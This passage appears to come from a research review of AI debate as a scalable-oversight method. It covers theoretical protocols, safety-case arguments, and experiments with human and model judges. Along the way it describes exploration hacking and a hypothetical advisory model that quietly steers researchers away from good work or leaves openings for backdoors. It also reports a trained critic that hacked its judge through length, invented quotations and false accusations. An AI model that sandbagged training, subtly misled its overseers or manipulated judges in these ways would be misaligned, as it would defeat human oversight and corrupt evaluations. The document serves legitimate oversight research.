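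The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds on average over many questions. Under the paper's assumptions, a trained prover answers all but a small fraction of them correctly. That is useful for training, where a model sees thousands of questions, but an overall safety assessment is a single question, and it could be one the prover answers incorrectly.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates the fewest bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. The defender writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and the challenger gives the number of a step it disputes. The judge reads that number, the step's result and its two inputs. For a computation of s steps, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million steps and 33 for about a billion.

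This efficiency provably extends to everything debate can decide. For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, so no protocol can do much better.

These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the debaters may produce an enormous amount of text, though the judge reads little of it. Reading a bit also takes much less work than making a human judgement. In this model, the judge confirms something like "1 and 0 gives 0". In the honesty experiment, ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 prompts, but deciding whether that prompt changed what the model believes could take an afternoon.

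### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for the same stable arguments, with stronger guarantees. The defender breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive, meaning its conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end of the debate, a person judges one claim.

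In one example, the defender says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on it are correct and support it. It claims that two thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, at least one sixth of all the papers must be wrongly counted as support. A challenger that picks at random from the supposed supporters therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or 1 in 4, chance of finding one. Here ρ is 4. It is much larger when the conclusion depends on every piece of evidence:

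| The conclusion holds if | The defender says | ρ | Smallest chance that one random pick finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers support it | Two thirds do | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| At least 50 of 99 papers support it | Exactly 50 do | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | All are | 99 | 1 in 99 |

The chance of finding an error shrinks with each level. With three levels and a ρ of 4, a single debate has at least a 1/4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates are enough to catch one with 95% confidence. If each claim has 99 subclaims, that is still far less work than checking all of the roughly 970,000 claims at the bottom level. If ρ were 50, the chance in each debate could be as low as 1 in 125,000.

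The protocol avoids the problem of hidden flaws because the challenger never needs to know which subclaim is false. The honest defender still has to know the answer to every subclaim it raises. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy may instead depend on the prover's in complicated ways.

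Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about how people judge comes from the judgements themselves. With d levels of equally sensitive claims, any such protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ. To get past this limit, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, and nobody has shown how to do that.

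### Questioning a single model

All of these protocols need a second AI system, but people more often question a single model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse this as a series of checks. The person asks the model for details, checks them, and accepts the claim once enough checks have succeeded. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out.

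Each check must have a known minimum chance of failing if the claim is false, whatever the model replies. For example, a conference organiser can test the claim that a schedule has no conflicts by checking one of its 50 requirements, chosen at random. If there is a conflict, the check has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Cutting the chance of missing a conflict to 5% would take 149 such checks.

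Unlike the debate theorems, this analysis allows for people making mistakes when they carry out a check, so more checking also means rejecting more true claims. Suppose that, counting the reviewer's mistakes, a false claim passes each check 55% of the time and a true one passes 98% of the time. After five checks, 5% of false claims and 90% of true claims remain. After 20 checks, almost no false claims remain, but the reviewer has also rejected a third of the true ones.

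Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value, and anyone using their method must supply the probabilities. The probabilities for the schedule come from picking a requirement at random. For the claim that an experiment measures honesty, though, nobody knows how often a follow-up question would expose an error.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A theorem about a game doesn't show that a particular model is safe. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched the additional argument that a developer would need. To conclude that a model is safe to use on some range of problems, the developer has to show that every equilibrium of the debate game is honest, that training has reached an equilibrium, and that the model remains safe in use. Pfau described the approach in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), while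 the sketch was still a draft.

The theorems address whether the equilibrium is honest, provided that the judge and the arguments meet their conditions. Whether training has reached an equilibrium is an empirical question. A model's score might stop rising because it has found the best strategy, or because it deliberately avoids trying behaviour that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. Pfau suggests slightly changing the model's internal weights to see whether its performance holds up, or searching for nearby situations in which it behaves badly. He says that researchers are still far from a training method that is guaranteed to prevent exploration hacking.

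A model can be unsafe to use even if each of its answers is good. A model that advises a research team may have many good answers to choose from each time. It could consistently choose those that lead the team away from a promising line of research, or that leave openings for a later backdoor in the team's code, and no single answer would look wrong. Pfau would like a training game in which a set of tests can't distinguish the model's choice among good answers from a random one, but this is still an idea.

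The premises depend on one another, so a better protocol can't make up for training that stopped short of an equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add two open problems: systematic errors in the human judgements and information that debaters hide in their subclaims. They say the sketch has "a lot more holes to fill".

### Applying the theory to research

Narrowing a dispute can make a difficult subject easy to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters eventually agree on how one object is built from others and that each part of the construction is unique, but still dispute whether the object itself is unique. A judge who doesn't know what the objects are can still see that it must be.

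The debate about the script ended well because the dispute happened to depend on a fact about a file. Research judgements don't always narrow to a fact like that. Suppose the question is whether press statements are a good test of how a model behaves under pressure. A debater could break it into whether the model will face other kinds of pressure, whether it would respond to them in the same way, and how similar the responses need to be. These questions are smaller but still fuzzy, and breaking them down further may never produce one that a person can settle by looking something up.

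The proofs avoid this difficulty because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If a protocol asks people whether a study is flawed, their answer counts as correct even if they all make the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for judges whose answers vary at random, but leave open what happens when judges are wrong about particular questions, which is the kind of error that makes a task hard to supervise.

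Irving and colleagues propose letting debaters argue that a question can't be settled, and having the judge reward them if they show why. This would suit much of alignment research, where "the evidence doesn't show this" is often the right answer. But the judge can't reward such arguments too readily, because a debate is useless if pleading ignorance always wins. A developer would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice if they did it too rarely.

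Combining evidence is also difficult. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expected this to work when the pieces of evidence simply add together, but weren't sure about other cases. The newer protocols partly address Bowkis and colleagues' objection about correlated evidence, because stability allows for any relationship between the errors.

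For example, suppose a developer will call a model safe if at least six of ten tests are sound evidence. The defender says that all ten are, but each has a 10% chance of being unsound. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more tests are unsound is about 0.16%. If all ten tests rest on one assumption and fail together, the chance is 10%. The worst possible pattern of errors gives 20%, which is the limit that stability sets, since ρ is 2 here. A developer who relied on that limit would avoid treating dependent tests as independent, but wouldn't learn which of the three figures was right. The estimator in prover-estimator debate can express such dependence, because it gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. But ten tests require 1,024 probabilities, and someone still has to know how the tests are related.

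The defender could also list the shared assumption as a separate subclaim that has to be true. Under the random-checking protocol, the challenger would then examine the assumption in a third of the debates and each test in a fifteenth, which seems a sensible use of a reviewer's time. But someone has to notice the assumption before the defender can list it or the challenger can object that it is missing. If nobody notices it, the debate will end with a human judge deciding whether one of the ten tests is sound, and a judge who shares the assumption will probably approve the test.

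## Experiments with human judges

The theorems about debate take the judge's accuracy as given, so researchers have to measure it with real people. The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard questions about long stories and, according to Carro and colleagues, found that short debates didn't help them answer. The next two studies reported gains from debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argue about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their human judges were right 88% of the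 time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

### Why a hidden story favours debate

Hiding the story from the judge is an easy way to make the debaters, who have read it, experts relative to the judge. Because the story is fiction, the judge can't answer from general knowledge. The debaters argue in their own words but can also quote the story. Software marks the genuine quotations, so the judge has a few facts to rely on. In Michael and colleagues' debates between humans, the judge had seen an average of 3.5% of the story by the end.

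This gives debate an advantage that it wouldn't have in most research review. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage that settles the question, which a dishonest consultant can leave out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Someone reviewing the honesty proposal has the whole document and can read every prompt. A debater might still point out the prompts that cite new evidence, but the reviewer could also find them without help, so debate would probably add less. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change the judge's mind.

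An overall safety assessment may be closer to the experiments in which the judge could not see the story, because nobody can read every transcript from a large programme of tests. A debater who found the one transcript in which the model sabotaged its task would be doing the same job as the students who quoted the decisive passage.

The ten-point gain in the student debates is also fairly uncertain. Its p-value was 0.04, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy comparison until June, and the participants changed over those months. The researchers ran partial checks for such differences.

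Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the students. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was less effective than humans at misleading judges, who reached the right answer in 87% of sessions with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant but only 60% with a dishonest human one. Khan and colleagues got more persuasive arguments from a newer model by generating 16 versions of each argument and having a model pick the best.

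### Claims that people already have opinions about

People reading about a fictional spaceship have no opinion to defend, unlike researchers assessing their own company's model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which many people had strong views. They collected 121 claims about COVID-19, some true and some false, from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones.

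The judge first gave a verdict on a claim and rated their confidence. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts, or a single copy argued for a verdict assigned at random. Each session lasted three rounds, in which GPT-4o could cite reference sources and the judge could ask questions. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' views | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
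|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate finished about ten points ahead of consultancy overall and 15 points ahead among mainstream judges. Among sceptics the lead was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about seven points from debate, so the results don't show that it works better for people with mainstream views. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.13). In the published version, Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change, and they report an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

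Consultancy made so little difference on average because judges mostly followed their consultants, who were right about half the time. In the session counts, the share of correct judges rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, which is better when lower, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence ratings were only slightly more useful than that after debate and were less useful after consultancy.

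### Ten topics from science and technology

Carro and colleagues' experiment, published in October 2026, had 507 participants and used topics on which most of them had weaker opinions. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, including controlled nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in living things. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, followed by ten pairs of narrower statements. One false general statement was that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. In a narrower pair about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research and then given up.

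Participants first chose between the two general statements, which showed whether they started with the right overall belief. They then chose between two narrower statements and rated their confidence. Next they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words on each side, or questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements (a consultancy). Finally they answered again. They were instructed not to look anything up. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nothing learned in one session could affect another. In the COVID-19 experiment, by contrast, the same judges completed several sessions.

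| | People | Right before | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 19 | 4 | 53 (57.6%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 16 | 18 | 39 (48.8%) |

Carro and colleagues compared the number of people who switched to the correct answer with the number who switched away from it. If debate didn't tend to move people toward the correct answer, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about three times in 1,000. After correction for multiple comparisons in the study, the p-value was 0.028. Consultancy had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 1.0), but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68.

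After the debate, 35% of the people who began with the wrong answer changed it, compared with 11% of those who began with the right one. This difference suggests that the debate group's improvement did not come only from people guessing again after a bad first guess, which was possible because the group started well below 50%. After a consultancy, people were about as likely to change a right answer (44%) as a wrong one (41%).

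Even so, the judges were far from reliable after a debate. With 92 people, a result of 57.6% has a 95% margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. Debate's final nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. The strongest evidence for debate in this experiment is the direction in which people changed their minds.

The gain came mainly from people who started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right after reading a debate in which one side had defended the truth. Accuracy among people who started with the right general belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, because each group had fewer than 50 people.

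A separate condition tested whether the benefit extends to a related question. After a debate about US policy on supersonic flight, for example, the researchers might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this condition were right 50.6% of the time on the first question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the related question afterwards. The statistics don't support Carro and colleagues' description of the benefit as transferring. The corrected p-value was 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy, from 49% to 67%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

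The argument for transfer is that people did about as well on a related question as others did on the original one. But the interval for the difference between those two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so most of the benefit could have been lost without the experiment detecting it. With so few people, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the difference is small.

The answer key may contain mistakes too. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from specialist sources, but no subject expert checked the finished pairs. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might dispute.

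### Voting and discussion

The researchers also tested group voting by forming 72 juries of three from participants who had read debates on the same question, though the jurors never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of juries before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. With either voting method, the gain from before to after the debate had a corrected p-value of 0.028. The weighted vote gave the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

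Ordinary voting can account for most of that advantage. Across the experiments that supplied the jurors, about 59% of people were right after reading the debate. By the jury formula, the majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Weighting votes by confidence got two more of the 72 groups right than ordinary voting did, the same advantage it had before the debate. That difference is too small to show that weighting helped.

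Shared beliefs limited the juries' accuracy, as the theory predicts. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time in groups where most members had started with the right general belief, but only 44% of the time where most had started with the wrong one, up from 19% before the debate. A developer choosing a panel wouldn't know which belief most of its members started with.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, small groups read a debate and then talked about it online for three to ten minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. In another, each participant discussed the question with two AI models, which argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within chance. Results from short conversations between strangers may not generalize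 to an expert panel that meets for a day, but for lay judges, collecting separate votes was simpler than discussion and worked at least as well.

### When the adviser is usually right

The consultants in these experiments defended answers assigned to them, but real assistants usually argue for the answer they consider most likely. *Confirmation Bias* calls the second arrangement open consultancy and argues that an oversight method should have to outperform it. A person who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time.

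Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of comparison matters. Their judges were right in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one. If the consultant is right with probability q, and judges respond in the same way, their expected accuracy is

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This reaches debate's 70% when q is about 0.7. With a more accurate consultant, the judges would have done better than they did with debate. The comparison is rough, because judges who knew a consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, and the same model might also have debated better on questions it understood.

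The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* tested open consultancy. The researchers gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help people check its answer.

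GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted every answer would also have been right 75% of the time. After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The research also raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong, though by less in those cases. Some participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support for its answer. One said a legal question was too hard to settle, so they had to lean towards the AI. GPT-4's lists of suggested research questions didn't solve this problem. For the twelve questions it got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

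An earlier experiment in the same paper was closer to debate. The researchers had 192 people chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and showed half of them a short AI-written argument for each answer. People who only chatted were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time, about as often as the model. The experiment used a single exchange of arguments with no replies, so it provides little evidence about longer debates. But the researchers knew of no published experiment in which people using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

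Matching the model's average accuracy isn't enough for safety work. A reviewer can do that by accepting every answer, but this passes on all of the model's mistakes, including any deliberate ones. A method that caught half of those mistakes could be valuable even if it also made reviewers reject enough correct answers to leave their overall accuracy unchanged. None of these experiments weighted errors by how much harm they would do.

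Style of argument also mattered in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where it shifted the verdicts of 369 judges by about nine points.

### From factual questions to research design

In the debate experiments described here, the judge chose between two stated answers, one of which was correct. In a debate about the honesty proposal, both debaters could be wrong. The defender could say that the design is sound and the critic that 1,000 propositions are too few, when the real fault is that the test ignores misleading omissions. A judge could then correctly decide that the sample is large enough and approve a flawed experiment. Researchers can't observe this kind of failure when they assign the correct answer to one of the debaters.

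Expert reviewers would have knowledge that these judges lacked, and they might also pay closer attention. Many of the wrong verdicts in the student debates were due to carelessness. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of these verdicts and had ended the debate after a single round in 25%. Some verdicts had more than one cause. The better half of their judges were right at least 90% of the time. Training and a rule against stopping early might therefore help.

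However, experts have intuitions too. In 29% of the wrong verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition that the judge already held. A specialist may hold such an intuition more firmly than a layperson, especially if colleagues share it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more from it than confident people did, but the difference was too uncertain to show that confidence reduces the benefit of debate.

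*Confirmation Bias* suggests that the bias it reports may be weaker with expert judges, because experts find the answers easier to evaluate. It also warns that even highly trained people may assume that a model which is good at everything else is also aligned. An employee who checks a model's claim to be safe would already know what the model says, and might have worked with it successfully for months.

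Researchers could test debate directly by planting flaws in complete research proposals. Specialists would read a proposal and record a verdict, then read either a debate about it or one model's honest assessment of it before deciding again. If 60% of verdicts were right with the single assessment, the researchers would need about 350 independent verdicts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%. Goel and colleagues' experts took 45 minutes to compare two research plans, and at 45 minutes per verdict the experiment would require about 525 hours. That is feasible, since Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of human judges' time, but their judges were annotators who needed no knowledge of AI safety, and it would be harder to find enough specialists.

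## Experiments with AI models as judges

A model can read a debate in seconds, so researchers can try many more tasks and variations with model judges than with specialists. Developers also need such judges for training, because reinforcement learning requires far more verdicts than people could give. However, results for one model may not hold for another, let alone for a person.

### Debate against a judge working alone

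*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used about five million model calls to compare debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone. The questions came from nine sets, and each question had two possible answers. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, much like the hidden stories in the experiments with people. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different ability judged.

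Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge working alone was a stronger baseline. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article helped more. On text questions with no hidden article, the effect of debate depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1), and the weakest and strongest judges both did worse. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so they had no information that it lacked.

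Kenton and colleagues also tested setups in which the stronger model chose its own answer. In open consultancy, judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On questions without a hidden article, these effects offset each other and overall accuracy hardly changed. A safety team might still accept rejecting more right answers in order to catch more wrong ones.

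### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied why debate helps some judges and not others. In their setup, a strong model proposes an answer and argues for it, and a second copy of the model acts as a critic, who may agree or disagree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, then decides whether the answer is correct. For comparison, the judge also hears the proposer without a critic, a setup called open consultancy. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

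They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. For each class of answer, correct or incorrect,

F1 = 2h / (2h + m + f)

where h is the number of answers the judge rightly puts in the class, m the number it misses and f the number it wrongly puts there. Macro-F1 is the average for the two classes. If 60 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

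Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no detectable effect on the other two. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself:

| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
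| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The range for the third pair reflects two different sets of instructions to the judge.

Debate helped only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the answer, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. For example, a critic of the honesty proposal might object that the script never repeats the neutral question for one file of prompts. To test that objection, the judge would have to look at the script instead of only noting that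 the critic has concerns about it.

These results complicate Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation. All the debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of the problems themselves but correctly judging 76% to 91% of proposed answers. This included the debaters in the two pairs for which debate had no effect. Even if a critic checks answers better than it solves problems, it doesn't help a judge that can check them equally well.

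Where debate helped, it mostly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 points. The share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. This is useful for training, where a model is rewarded for mistakes the judge accepts. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate.

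When judges did benefit from the critic, their macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, about what they would have scored by adopting its verdicts. This is fine if the critic is honest, and nothing in the experiment rewarded it for dishonesty. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the work, objected that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with an assistant. The researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. Their results show that a weak judge can use good advice, but not whether it can resist a critic that is trying to win.

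The explanation also rests on only five pairs, and the three that gained were the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds mathematics problems and puts more weight on the judge's own ability, which the original paper found didn't predict the result. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before using debate on a new task. This test requires known answers, so a team couldn't run it on its honesty proposals. The paper hypothesizes that a critic might expose a hidden causal assumption in a proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment.

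### When arguments make a judge worse

Carro and colleagues, whose human judges gained from debate, also showed debates on the same topics to several models, with mixed results:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
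| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant after the debates. Gemma then did no better than random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's loss could be due to chance, but its accuracy fell slightly more after a consultancy (from 84.4% to 76.6%, p = 0.041).

The five larger models started at 85% or more and had little room to improve, while the human judges started at 41%, so these results don't show that people can learn from debate and models can't. Carro and colleagues tried to even out the starting points by instructing the models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, which lowered their initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points and GPT-4o's by seven, but didn't significantly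 change that of the other three large models. When its instructions contained the false belief, even Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 20% of the time after a debate. But a model that sticks to a false belief may just be following its instructions, so these figures may be weak evidence of how models handle their own mistakes.

Discussion between judges could make their verdicts worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the true belief and was in the minority after the debate gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time. A judge who alone had the false belief and was in the minority switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models, with different personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy after discussion. Panels of seven copies of the same model showed no such improvement, which supports using mixed panels.

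Some of debate's difficulties may come from forcing each side to keep defending its first answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 difficult questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. The models looked for the crux of their disagreement and could change their minds, and a weak judge then gave the final answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, 57.0% after reading two independent consultants and 49.2% after a debate. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would have scored about the same as debate.

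The collaborative method leaves the judge with little to do, though. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues examined, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 of 607 times. Always choosing the stronger model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models reason in good faith, and they warn that the models may agree on a wrong answer. The method could help a team get better answers from models it trusts, but it doesn't protect the judge when both models miss the same error.

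### Training a model against a critic

These experiments used models without further training, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models. Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran an early test of this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters on questions about articles hidden from the judge. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Each debater was assigned an answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would make a model's own answers more accurate.

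In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues on competition mathematics, a model trained on a judge's verdicts learned to impersonate the judge. The model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, acted as both the generator, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which wrote a short argument against it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was a weaker model that the researchers left unchanged throughout training. It could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

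The generator's reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that favour its solution, and the critic's is 1 minus that share, so six favourable votes give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues let the critic argue unfairly or even lie because the developer keeps only the generator's first answer after training.

The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts alone and with training on the true answers, which served as an approximate upper limit. They measured the best accuracy that each method reached on problems kept out of training:

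| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

The performance gap recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

So the "45%" is an improvement of about two percentage points. It is also sensitive to the upper limit, which comes from a single training run. If the true limit were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same two points would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

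Accuracy at the end of training matters more than peak accuracy, because a team without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training. The model would pass through 72.63% without anybody noticing. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling as it did with the judge alone.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, a common alternative to scoring each one, sped up the reward hacking.

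Training also overcame instructions to give wrong answers. When Kenton and colleagues gave the generator such instructions, its accuracy started much lower but eventually reached a similar peak, because correct solutions were easier to defend. They call this a mild test. An instruction is easier to train away than a learned goal that the model might hide.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and soon won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins every time, correct and wrong solutions both earn no reward, so the generator can't learn which is better.

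The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

Even with a limit, the critic's reviews were flawed. It sometimes found steps that the generator had skipped, but it also complained about ambiguous wording in the problem and used bold type and capital letters. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, one telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and the other to present the strongest case against them. Both produced the same behaviour by the end of training, because the reward favoured attacking the solution in either case.

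In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic became bolder, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the generator of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to that of the normal judge without a reply. This helps explain why rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, where the critic had nothing to gain from false accusations.

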